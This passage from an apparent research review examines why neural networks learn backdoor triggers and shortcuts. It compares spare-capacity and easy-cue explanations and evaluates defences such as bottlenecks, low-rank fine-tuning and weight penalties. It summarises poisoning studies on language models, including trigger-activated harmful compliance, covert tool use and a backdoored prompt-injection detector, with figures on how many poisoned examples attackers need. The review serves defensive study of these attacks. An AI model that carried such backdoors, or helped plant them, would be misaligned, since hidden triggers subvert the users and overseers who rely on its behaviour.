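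This distinction is not visible in the two-coordinate example, because the only way to fit the poisoned examples there is to increase c. A large network could instead memorize each poisoned image and ignore the trigger on new ones. The theorem rules this out only when there are far more poisoned examples than attackers use. Manoj and Blum note that arguments from VC dimension do not explain how neural networks generalize. Spare capacity makes it possible for a network to learn the trigger rule, but something else, such as a preference for easy cues, has to explain why it does.

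Clean-label attacks make the gap clearer. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to positive inputs in the two-coordinate example and leaves their labels correct. The rule with c = 0 then fits every training example, so a learner that only minimizes errors can do so without using the trigger. Manoj and Blum's framework does not cover these attacks. Their argument that a perfect backdoor requires spare capacity would still apply, but their argument that spare capacity is enough would not.

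Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study what training prefers in linear models with a penalty on large weights. They vary the strength α of the trigger in the training data while keeping the trigger at test time fixed. With a squared-error loss and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the weight that the model puts on the trigger is approximately

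weight on trigger = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C depend on the data, the penalty and the poisoning rate. The weight rises until α reaches √(B/C) and then falls. If A and B are 1 and C is 0.25, it is 1.00 at a strength of 2 and 0.47 at a strength of 8. Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the ASR of a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with a small patch in the corner.

The two-coordinate example suggests why. If the training trigger has size 10, the learner can stop with c just above 0.2, and a test trigger of size 1 then flips no inputs. If the training trigger has size 1, c must exceed 2, and the same test trigger flips every negative input. The trigger that is easiest to fit may therefore get the least weight, which complicates the idea that easier cues always have more influence.

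Flynn and colleagues also prove that, for the squared-error loss, a trigger does the most damage when it points in the direction where real data vary least. In the two-coordinate example, real data do not vary at all in the second direction. Their result extends the idea of an unused coordinate to data that vary at least slightly in every direction. Such data may have zero memorization capacity under Manoj and Blum's definition.

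Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compare two ways of training the same network. In the "lazy" regime its internal features stay nearly frozen, while in the "rich" regime they adapt to the data. Their mathematical model is a single neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

where u is the direction of a feature that the neuron can learn. Poisoned data make β non-zero if u overlaps with the trigger, which turns the squared term into a trigger detector. Let π be the share of the attacked class that is poisoned. To keep the ASR constant as π shrinks, the attacker needs a trigger of strength

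α ∝ π^(−1/2) without feature learning

α ∝ π^(−1/4) with feature learning

With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger has to be ten times as strong in the first case but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second. The analysis assumes that u points towards the trigger as closely as possible. When Seddik and Seddik trained u by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. They also trained a neural network in both regimes on several image sets. At every level of poisoning, a weaker trigger was enough to backdoor it with feature learning, although it had the same number of parameters in both regimes.

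The share of poisoned data matters in these formulas, which seems to contradict Manoj and Blum. The results differ because Seddik and Seddik assume that clean inputs vary in every direction, including the trigger's, and use a squared-error loss that balances all the examples. More clean data therefore pull the model back towards ignoring the trigger. They present their result as a possible reason why backdooring a language model takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. But feature learning only weakens the dependence on the share of poisoned data. If the clean data grew a hundredfold and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, then under their formula, the trigger would still have to be 3.2 times as strong.

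In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) predict that less capacity during fine-tuning protects against backdoors. They compare LoRA with full fine-tuning using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. When two versions of a network differ in only one layer, the LoRA kernel is never larger than the full one if the rank is at most the layer's width and the initial weights are small. Liang and colleagues interpret a smaller kernel as a sign that poisoned examples disturb the model less.

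A smaller kernel also slows learning of everything else, including the task, so this prediction may be about speed as much as about backdoors. The theory assumes infinitely wide layers and a kernel that stays constant during training, which is the lazy regime in which Seddik and Seddik found triggers harder to plant. Liang and colleagues also expect LoRA's simplicity to make it more vulnerable to poisoning that aims only to reduce accuracy. Kernel size alone does not explain why low capacity would protect against backdoors but increase vulnerability to this other kind of poisoning.

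### Whether any practical network has zero memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum's main example of zero capacity is a linear classifier whose real inputs fill a convex region, such as a solid ball, except for the boundary between the classes. Tilting the classifier even slightly would make it mislabel a wedge of real inputs. No other linear classifier agrees with h\* on all real data, so none can contain a backdoor and still label that data correctly.

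The result changes if the inputs have unused dimensions. If real data occupy s of d dimensions and the attacker can add any pattern, the memorization capacity of linear classifiers is at least d − s. With data in 20 of 100 dimensions, an attacker could plant 80 backdoors at once. The attacker does not need to know which dimensions are unused, because a random direction will probably work as a trigger if there are enough unused dimensions. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) reduces the number needed from the order of s·log(s/δ)/γ² to the order of (s + log(1/δ))/γ², where γ is the distance between the boundary and the nearest real input. For s = 100 and δ = 0.01, that is about nine times fewer, ignoring constant factors.

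A flexible class can have positive capacity even when the data fill the whole input space. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the class allows the label to change sign up to d times. If the correct rule needs s changes, each pair of spare changes can create an exception at a single point, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down.

Practical networks seem to fail both conditions for zero capacity. First, their inputs leave much of the input space unused. In the first BadNets experiment, the corner pixels of the original digits were always dark, so they played the same role as x₂. A rare word with its own set of weights in a language model is a similar unused coordinate. Second, the networks are flexible. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that several successful architectures could memorize their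 entire training sets. That result is about total capacity, not the capacity left after learning the task, but it makes it unlikely that exactly none is left.

Manoj and Blum calculate memorization capacity only for simple classes, and nobody can infer it from a network's parameter count. A designer could try to reduce it to zero by removing unused inputs or by shrinking the network until it can't respond to them. But a network that small would probably also make mistakes on real data. The class would then contain no perfect classifier, so neither theorem would apply, even though this is the range of sizes where the two predictions disagree.

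## Whether reducing capacity keeps backdoors out

If backdoors depend on spare capacity, restricting a model's capacity should impair the backdoor before the task, whereas it should impair the task first if triggers are easy cues. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues appear to strongly support the spare-capacity explanation. They reasoned that because RoBERTa learns to classify film reviews before it learns a trigger, a model with barely enough capacity for the reviews would never learn the trigger.

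### Weights from a bottleneck

Zhu and colleagues froze RoBERTa's own weights and trained only a set of added weights. They used three standard ways of adding them: LoRA; adapters, which are small extra layers; and prefix-tuning, which puts trainable vectors in front of the text's own vectors. They thought these methods still left too much capacity, because the added weights in one layer can change independently of those in another. So they generated all the added weights from one small network:

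V = P₂(σ(P₁(E)))

E is a trainable vector. P₁ turns it into d numbers, σ is a non-linear operation, and P₂ expands the d numbers into V, the full list of added weights. The researchers varied d, the width of the bottleneck, from 256 down to 1.

Narrowing the bottleneck sharply reduced the attack's success when the trigger was an inserted word. With adapters, reducing the bottleneck size from 32 to 4 cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy on film reviews fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. The effect was similar with LoRA and prefix-tuning, and on two other data sets.

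They also tried fine-tuning the whole model without a bottleneck, for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate. The table shows the ASR for two harder triggers in film reviews, with clean accuracy in brackets. The bottleneck results are for LoRA.

| Trigger | Least restricted | Bottleneck of 1 | One epoch | Learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 100% (95%) | 42.2% (92.8%) | 35.2% (90.8%) | 60.8% (91.6%) |
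| Biblical style | 86–87% (94–95%) | 60.9% (91.4%) | 61.8% (93.8%) | 42.2% (91.8%) |

All three restrictions weakened these backdoors, but none removed them. At a bottleneck of 1, a trigger based on sentence structure also kept an ASR of 42.1% with a poisoning rate of 10%, and 65.9% with 20%. Some of the 42.1% is probably unrelated to the backdoor, since a clean BERT model also gives the target label to about a quarter of such reviews, but the rise to 65.9% must come from the poison.

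Training for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate hardly helped against the structural trigger in news stories. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rewriting a news story to insert the trigger changes it so much that the trigger becomes easy to learn. This explanation fits the shortcut account.

They compared their approach with four existing defences, which left an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 80% for the sentence, structure and style triggers. Theirs left about 42% for each. But the result for the sentence trigger came from the bottleneck restriction, and the result for the style trigger came from the lowest learning rate. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, so could not tell which restriction to choose.

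### What the bottleneck restricts

When d is 1, P₂ receives a single number s and multiplies it by a list p, which has one trainable entry for each added weight. If s is not zero, training can produce any list of weights V by making p equal to V/s. For example, if s is 0.5, p = (6, −10) gives the weights (3, −5). A bottleneck of 1 can therefore reach the same weights as a bottleneck of 256.

The bottleneck would be a real restriction if P₂ were frozen, because V could then move only along a fixed line. But Zhu and colleagues write that they train P₁, P₂ and E together. (The argument assumes that their code follows the equation.)

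The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain the protection either. P₂ alone has at least as many trainable parameters as there are added weights, so the bottleneck version trains more parameters than ordinary LoRA or adapters do. Yet Zhu and colleagues report that ordinary LoRA and adapters did not protect the model well under normal settings.

The width of the bottleneck does affect how fast the weights move. Suppose the bottleneck units output h₁ to h_d, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to V. A step of gradient descent on P₂, with learning rate η, changes V by

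ΔV = −η (h₁² + … + h_d²) g

If the outputs are similar in size, V changes 256 times as much per step with 256 units as with one. The formula leaves out the changes in P₁ and E. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step, but having more units still produces a larger total change in V. A narrow bottleneck should therefore act much like a low learning rate.

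This would explain why fewer epochs and a lower learning rate also help, although neither makes the model smaller. It fits less well with cases Zhu and colleagues found where the bottleneck helped but the other two restrictions, within the range they tried, were not enough. A direct test would be to keep the bottleneck at 1 and train for much longer. If the ASR eventually rose to the level seen with a wide bottleneck, the protection would have come from slower learning.

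On this reading, the bottleneck makes the model learn less in a given time without limiting what it can express. This protects the model if training ends after it has learned the task but before it has learned the trigger, so the model must learn the task first. Networks that start from random weights usually learn the trigger first, so there would be no good time to stop training them. Even with the pretrained VGG16, training for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate did not protect against a blended trigger.

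### The cost to rare examples

Zhu and colleagues' mixture of film reviews and a few hundred news stories contained no trigger, so it shows what the same restrictions do to a rare but legitimate task. Accuracy on each task was as follows:

| Restriction | Film reviews (94% of the data) | News stories (6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck from 32 to 1 | 94.56% → 92.20% | 95.42% → 71.21% |
| Epochs from 10 to 1 | 94.95% → 93.68% | 92.79% → 83.92% |
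| Learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 94.23% → 91.93% | 93.05% → 69.13% |

The narrowest bottleneck and the lowest learning rate gave almost the same pair of results, as they should if both mainly slow training down.

Accuracy on the news stories fell by about a quarter, even though they were correctly labeled and contained no shortcut. The restrictions evidently suppress rare patterns in general. The protection would therefore hurt users who need the model to handle unusual cases, and average accuracy on an ordinary test set would barely show the loss. A natural shortcut shared by most training examples, such as the water behind waterbirds, is not rare and would presumably survive.

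### Penalties on large weights

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, restricted models in a way that does limit the final result. They trained classifiers by minimizing

L(clean data, w) + β L(poisoned data, w) + λ‖w‖²

where w is the list of weights and λ sets the penalty on large ones. The number β controls how much the poisoned examples count, from not at all (0) to as much as the clean ones (1). A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images, measured against the attacker's label, as β rises. The faster it falls, the more easily the classifier learns the backdoor. To compare classifiers by a single number, Cinà and colleagues take the slope of the curve at β = 0 and rescale it:

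θ = −(2/π) · arctan(∂L/∂β)

A value near 1 means that giving the poisoned examples even a little weight sharply lowers the loss, while a value near 0 means that the classifier hardly responds to them.

The experiments used several linear classifiers and a support vector machine (SVM) whose boundary can curve. Each classifier learned from 1,500 examples to separate two classes of images, such as sevens from ones or aeroplanes from frogs. For photographs, the classifiers took features from a pretrained network as input.

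The curves became steeper with a weaker penalty (or, in the SVM, a boundary that could bend more sharply), a higher poisoning rate, or a larger or more visible trigger. Flexible classifiers learned the backdoor with almost no increase in their loss on clean images, even at high poisoning rates, while strongly penalized ones learned it slowly.

Cinà and colleagues found a region of settings between these extremes where clean accuracy is high and the attack mostly fails. For the SVM, these settings combine a strong penalty with a gently curved boundary. (One sentence in the paper places the region for linear classifiers at weak penalties. This is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's learning curves and its advice to penalize as much as possible.) The region shrinks when the trigger is larger or more visible.

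Slow learning can explain the bottleneck result, but it cannot explain this one. Each of these training problems has a single minimum, so a classifier trained until it reaches that minimum ends with the same weights however fast it learns. The penalty changes where the minimum is. As β rose, the weights of the linear classifiers grew, and in the digit classifier the weights in the trigger's corner became large. This is what one would expect from the theory of memorization capacity, in which a cap on the weight norm blocks small triggers but not large ones.

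The same kind of penalty had the opposite effect in Bombari and Mondelli's linear regression, where it made the model depend on a natural spurious cue. The difference may come from how many examples contain the cue or trigger. A cue that appears in most examples helps a model reach low loss with small weights, whereas a trigger that contradicts the core feature in a tenth of them requires extra weight. If so, a penalty that protects against backdoors could make a model rely more on image backgrounds.

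A defender would have trouble finding the safe region. Calculating θ is faster than retraining on poisoned data for every setting, but it still requires examples with the trigger, or at least a good guess at the trigger. The measure was also of little use in neural networks. When estimated close to β = 0, it was above 0.99 in all eight settings that Cinà and colleagues tested, although the ASR ranged from 42% to 95%.

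### Low-rank fine-tuning

Lowering the rank in ordinary LoRA limits which weight changes are possible, whereas narrowing Zhu and colleagues' bottleneck does not. Liang and colleagues predicted that a lower rank protects against backdoors, and tested this by fine-tuning BERT-large on six two-class language tasks. They poisoned between 0.1% and 0.45% of the training data, using a short string of punctuation as the trigger. On film reviews and on pairs of possibly duplicate questions, models trained with LoRA at rank 8 did up to 30% better under the attack than fully fine-tuned ones. On a grammar task, there was little difference. Accuracy on clean data was about the same for both methods.

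They then varied the rank from 4 to 512 and found that higher ranks gave less protection against the backdoor. When they instead flipped 30% of the labels at random, with no trigger, higher ranks did better, and on film reviews accuracy dropped sharply at ranks below about 16. Low rank therefore did not make the model better at ignoring bad data in general.

The learning rate was also ten times lower for full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA than for low-rank LoRA. A lower rate should make a trigger harder to learn, so this difference probably weakened the result rather than producing it, though learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning are not directly comparable.

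Above a certain rank, LoRA can express as much as full fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues explain that their theory concerns how the parameters can move during training, not what the trained model could express. Their explanation is thus closer to slower or smoother learning than to a lack of capacity for the trigger.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* measured how well low rank protects against a backdoor in Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's task was to recognize prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the average ASR was 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Clean accuracy was between 95% and 97% at every rank. The lowest rank therefore weakened the backdoor without harming performance on the task, as the spare-capacity explanation predicts.

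But the protection was small. At rank 16, the ASR was 45.6% with 18 poisoned examples and 56.1% with 19, so halving the rank had about the same effect as removing six of the attacker's 25 examples. All the adapters also trained for only 200 steps, so a rank of 8 may only have delayed the backdoor.

*Poison with Style* (2026) similarly reports that, for models that write computer code, the attack success rate rises as the LoRA rank increases from 4 to 32, and attributes this to higher ranks coming closer to full fine-tuning.

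Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA did not protect RoBERTa, but they tested poisoning rates from 2.5% to 20%, far above the rates at which Liang and colleagues found a benefit. The two results are consistent if low rank mainly raises the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs.

Reducing the rank after training acts on a model that has already learned the trigger. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), a backdoor triggered by a white square in the corner of the image had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.0% on a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. Reducing the network's final layer to rank 8 left the ASR above 95%. The paper interprets this as a sign of how easily the network learns the square. However, a final layer with ten outputs has a rank of at most ten, so this was a mild reduction.

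Training only a few parameters can even preserve a backdoor. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when users download a backdoored model and fine-tune it on clean data. One trigger was a meaningless word in film reviews. After full fine-tuning, its attack success rate (ASR) was 77.6% in BERT, 13.8% in RoBERTa and 33.7% in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. After P-tuning, which trains only a few added prompt vectors, it was over 99% in all three.

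Zhao and colleagues explain that full fine-tuning can overwrite the link between the trigger and the label, while changing only a few parameters leaves it in place. A version of P-tuning with more trainable parameters reduced the attack success rate in RoBERTa to 43.8%. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) disputes the common view that low rank is the main reason LoRA fails to remove backdoors. Whatever the reason, a restriction that makes new associations harder to learn also makes old ones harder to erase, so whether it protects a user depends on whether the attacker planted the backdoor before or during the restricted training.

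### Model size and the number of poisoned documents

None of these fine-tuning methods makes the model itself smaller. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so they trained the largest model on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by several hundred random tokens.

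The experiments measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the model was producing noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training.

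Model size and clean data grew together in this design, so their effects could have cancelled out. More clean data might dilute the poison, while a larger model might need fewer examples to learn it. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which made little difference. If dilution has little effect, size cannot have much effect either, at least in this range. However, the number of documents required is only known to lie between 100 and 250 at each size, so it could differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5.

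This result agrees with the shortcut account, under which smaller models are no safer. But it is a weak test of whether backdoors depend on spare capacity, because even a model with 600 million parameters has plenty of room to learn a rule about one phrase. A stronger test would use models barely large enough to do the task.

Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples in other settings. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% gave similar results once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. They suggest that it needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned examples, so the amount of training on the trigger matters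 as well as the number of examples. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate.

Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varies widely. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), where poisoned examples teach a model to answer "Sure" when a trigger is present, the attack success rate (ASR) rose quickly after about 50 poisoned examples. This held for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to make a model with 4 billion parameters use a software tool covertly. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when poison made up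 nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. Clean examples kept the behaviour tied to the trigger, and when poisoned examples outnumbered them, the model misbehaved even without it.

In some comparisons, the larger model was more vulnerable. With 5 poisoned examples, the prompt-injection backdoor reached an ASR of 58% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen and 0% in the 1.5-billion version. With 15 examples, the larger model's ASR was close to its maximum and the smaller model's was 31%. Pretraining seems to have led RoBERTa to learn the task before the trigger, but it apparently made the trigger easier for Qwen to learn.

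Cinà and colleagues found a similar gap between two pretrained image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. With 5% of the images poisoned and ten epochs of fine-tuning, the ASR was 41.6% in the smaller network and 72.0in the larger, while clean accuracy was 95.9% and 97.8%. After 50 epochs, the ASR had risen to 52.6% and 80.7%. The networks differed far more in ASR than in clean accuracy, as expected if backdoors depend on spare capacity. But both were trained for the same number of epochs at the same learning rate, so the larger one may have learned everything faster. Raising the poisoning rate to 15% closed most of the gap, with an ASR of 88.0% in ResNet-18 and 94.4% in ResNet-50 after ten epochs.

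## Whether smaller models rely less on natural shortcuts

Unlike a backdoor, a natural shortcut can replace the core feature on most of the training set, so a model that relies on it needs extra capacity only for the examples where the shortcut fails. Researchers have found that larger models can rely on the shortcut more, perhaps because they can memorize those exceptions, or less, perhaps because they can learn the core feature.

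### Over-parameterization and minority groups

The best-known evidence that larger models rely more on shortcuts is *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), in which Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied model size on two sets of photographs. A model is over-parameterized when it is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender was the spurious cue because blond men made up less than 1% of the training set. In the other set, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background was the spurious cue.

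For CelebA they varied the width of a ten-layer convolutional network. For the birds they took features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, turned them into between 1 and 10,000 random non-linear combinations, and trained only a linear classifier on those. In both cases they weighted each example by 1/p, where p is the share of the data in its group (its combination of label and cue), so all the blond men together counted as much as all the blond women.

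| Data | Model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Over-parameterized | 0% | over 60% |
| Birds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Birds | Over-parameterized | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average error on test data fell as the models grew, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen the largest one.

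Smaller models had lower worst-group error only when training gave more weight to mistakes on the rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the same models without this weighting, worst-group error was over 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, regardless of model size.

A small model cannot memorize the rare examples, so if they carry a large weight, it has to learn a rule that works for them too. A model that can fit every example doesn't need such a rule. In the linear case, training approaches the same max-margin solution however the examples are weighted.

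Sagawa and colleagues propose that a large model learns whichever rule leaves the fewest examples to memorize. They tested this on 3,000 artificial examples in which the cue matched the label 90% of the time and the core feature was much noisier than the cue. A model that uses the cue has to memorize about 300 exceptions. A model that instead averages the core feature's 100 noisy coordinates would get about 16% of the labels wrong and have to memorize about 480 examples. By this rough count, using the cue leaves fewer examples to memorize, but it would leave more if the cue matched only 80% of the labels, because there would then be 600 exceptions. Worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at around 55% for large ones. When the groups were equally common, or the cue was noisy enough compared with the core feature, larger models did better on the worst group.

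They proved a version of this for a linear model that can use extra noise coordinates to memorize individual examples. The squared weights needed for the cue rule grow with the number of exceptions, while those needed for the core rule grow with the size of the whole training set. Worst-group error is at least two thirds with enough noise coordinates, but can stay below a quarter without them. The theorem assumes an extreme imbalance, with at most one exception in about 2,000 examples.

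If imbalance is the cause, larger models should do no worse once it is removed. Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples at random until all four groups were equally large, which left 3.4% of CelebA. Larger models then had a lower worst-group error than smaller ones. An over-parameterized network reached 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full dataset with weighted examples, and their average errors were almost equal. Large models' reliance on shortcuts therefore evidently depends on the training data.

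### Depth and a hidden penalty

Hermann and colleagues trained ReLU networks over a grid of depths and widths on their artificial data, using a cue that was less predictive than the core feature but much more available. The shortcut bias increased with depth. They claim no trend for width, so this is evidence about depth and not about the number of parameters in general.

They also compared networks of the same size. Among networks with two hidden layers of 128 units and the same number of parameters, those with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than those with no non-linear operation. The best possible classifier for these data is linear, so even the smallest network could use the core feature correctly, and additional layers could only add bias.

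Bombari and Mondelli reach a related conclusion by theory. They analyse a random-features model, which passes the input through a fixed random layer and trains only the p weights on its output. With a squared-error loss and far more weights than examples, its predictions approach those of a linear regression with the penalty

effective penalty = (2d/n) · (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p) · (λ/μ₁²)

Here 2d is the number of input dimensions, n is the number of examples, and λ is the practitioner's chosen penalty. μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the random layer's operation. The first term is positive even when λ is zero, so this model should depend on the cue just as a penalized linear regression does.

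They tested this with 800 input dimensions and 2,000 examples. With tanh units, the effective penalty was about 0.05, and the model relied on the cue even though λ was zero. With an almost linear operation, the effective penalty was about 0.005, and the reliance nearly disappeared. A two-layer ReLU network also relied on the cue with little or no penalty, whether trained on coloured digits or on photographs of boats and trucks.

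The first term does not contain p. Once the model is very wide, widening it further does not increase the effective penalty. The theory therefore explains a difference between a plain linear model and a wide non-linear one, but does not predict that reliance on shortcuts keeps growing with size.

In Bombari and Mondelli's regression, regularization through a penalty on large weights creates dependence on the cue. Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty lowered the worst-group error of large models, but this again required the group weights. The penalty stops a large model from memorizing the rare examples, so their extra weight matters again. With ordinary training, strong penalties left worst-group error as bad as before or made it worse, which is compatible with the regression theory.

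### Shortcuts in prompts

Language models can also pick up a shortcut from a prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models a few labelled examples, such as film reviews with their sentiment, then a new text to classify. They added a cue, either a word or a neutral sentence, to the examples with one label, and added the same cue to test texts with a different label. The fall in accuracy measures how far the model follows the cue. Adding the cue only to the examples changed accuracy by at most 6.4 points, so the fall was not simply due to the cue making the examples less useful.

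They conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. For the OPT family of models, averaging their results over four data sets and both kinds of cue gives the following:

| Parameters | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.2 points |
| 2.7 billion | 18.2 points |
| 6.7 billion | 19.5 points |
| 13 billion | 25.9 points |

The trend comes almost entirely from the largest model, and not every test follows it. On product reviews with a sentence as the cue, the largest model lost 34.6 points of accuracy and the others lost between 49 and 59. Results from two GPT-2 models support the conclusion more clearly, but the smaller one started at about 50% accuracy on two-label tasks. It had not learned the task from the prompt, so it had little accuracy to lose. The larger GPT-2 is smaller than every OPT model, yet it lost 51 points on one set of film reviews with a word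 as the cue, more than any OPT model did.

To learn from a prompt, a model must detect what the examples have in common. A model that is better at this will detect both the sentiment and the planted word. In prompts with eight examples, performance fell more when the cue was in only one example than when it was in half. Larger models may be more sensitive to any pattern in the prompt, relevant or not.

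### A fake-news benchmark

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, compares a linear model with a transformer on a popular dataset of real and fake news articles. All the real articles come from Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so a model can tell them apart by house style without judging their truth. "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma removed the name, the topic field and duplicate articles, and a linear classifier still scored 0.981 on F1, which combines the share of fake articles the model catches with the share of its "fake" labels that are correct. After Verma also removed the 1,000 most telling words, it still scored 0.926, because the cue is the overall style of writing, which deleting a list of words cannot remove.

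Verma tested how much the models depended on the shortcut by training them on some topics and testing them on others. The measure was average precision, which is 1 when a model ranks every fake article above every real one. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 for the linear model with the best validation score. For DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer with about 66 million parameters, it fell from 1.0000 to 0.8711, a drop about 2.5 times as large. At its normal threshold, DistilBERT labelled almost every article in the new topics as fake, and its F1 was 0.26, down from 0.9995 on validation articles from the old topics.

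The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because the ratio of 2.5 depends on which linear model is used. Logistic regression, another linear model, lost 9.7 points. DistilBERT's average precision on the new topics had a mean of 0.861 over five training runs. Its best run reached 0.923, above logistic regression's 0.902 but below the other linear model's 0.9475.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from capacity. Unlike the linear models, DistilBERT was pretrained and received punctuation and digits. Verma argues that the richer input favours DistilBERT and so cannot explain its larger loss, but punctuation is part of house style and may have given DistilBERT another spurious cue. When Verma tested the models on short political claims from a different collection, all of them performed close to chance, and DistilBERT was marginally the best. Neither kind of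 model had learned to judge truth, so greater capacity had not made DistilBERT worse at it.

### When only the larger model learns the rule

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a task on which larger models stop relying on a shortcut and smaller ones do not. They trained small transformers on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. The test had 2,048 sequences in which the cue always indicated the wrong label, so a model that had learned only the shortcut would score close to 0%. A run succeeded if the model reached 100% at any check during 15,000 passes through the training data.

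The table shows the share of 30 runs that succeeded, depending on how often the cue matched the label in training:

| Layers | Attention heads per layer | Match in 50% | Match in 70% | Match in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 43% | 77% |

When the cue matched 90% of the labels, two-layer models often learned the true rule and one-layer models almost never did. When the cue matched only half the labels, and so was uninformative, the smallest model succeeded most often. The two-layer models therefore did better when there was a shortcut to learn first, but not at this kind of arithmetic in general.

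Chou and Hoang attribute this to shortcut saturation. The model quickly learns the cue and classifies 90% of the examples confidently, so the loss and gradients on those examples shrink almost to zero. The exceptions to the cue still have high loss and large gradients. In a two-layer model, these gradients can build the true rule in one layer while the other keeps the shortcut. In a one-layer model, both rules need the same parameters, and more examples support the shortcut. Saturation doesn't occur when the cue matches only half the labels, because the model never learns the cue.

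They measured the gradients to support this. At a 90% match, the average gradient on exceptions was 8.8 times as large as on other examples in one-layer models with one head, and 16.8 times in two-layer models with two. However, a ratio near 9 is also what a model that has stopped improving should show. If G₁ is the average gradient on the matching examples and G₂ the average on the exceptions, training comes to a standstill when

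0.9 · G₁ + 0.1 · G₂ = 0

so G₂ must point the opposite way and be nine times as large. The one-layer models fit this almost exactly, since their two gradients were nearly opposite. Their exceptions produced large gradients that merely balanced the greater number of matching examples. Saturation cannot then be enough to free a model from the shortcut. The model also needs some change of parameters that helps the exceptions without harming the rest, and a second layer may provide it.

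The models' attention changed as this explanation predicts. One-layer models with one head ended with 99% of their attention on the largest number. Two-layer models with two heads ended with 22% in successful runs and 62% in the others. Chou and Hoang describe these results as correlational because they did not intervene on the gradients or the attention.

The advantage of depth does not hold for every task, but it was just as large when the cue was the first number in the sequence instead of the largest. In an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, two-layer models with two heads succeeded in every run, even when the cue was uninformative. One-layer models with one head, however, succeeded in 80% of runs at a 70% match and 10% at a 90% match.

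Other versions of the task used the remainder of the sum after division by three, so an uninformative cue matches a third of the labels. With the first number as the cue, two-layer models succeeded in 80% to 93% of runs when the cue matched well over or well under a third of the labels, and never when it matched a third. With the largest number as the cue, the order reversed. One-layer models with one head succeeded in half the runs when the cue matched 50% of the labels, while no two-layer model succeeded in more than 27% of runs at any level of matching. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal.

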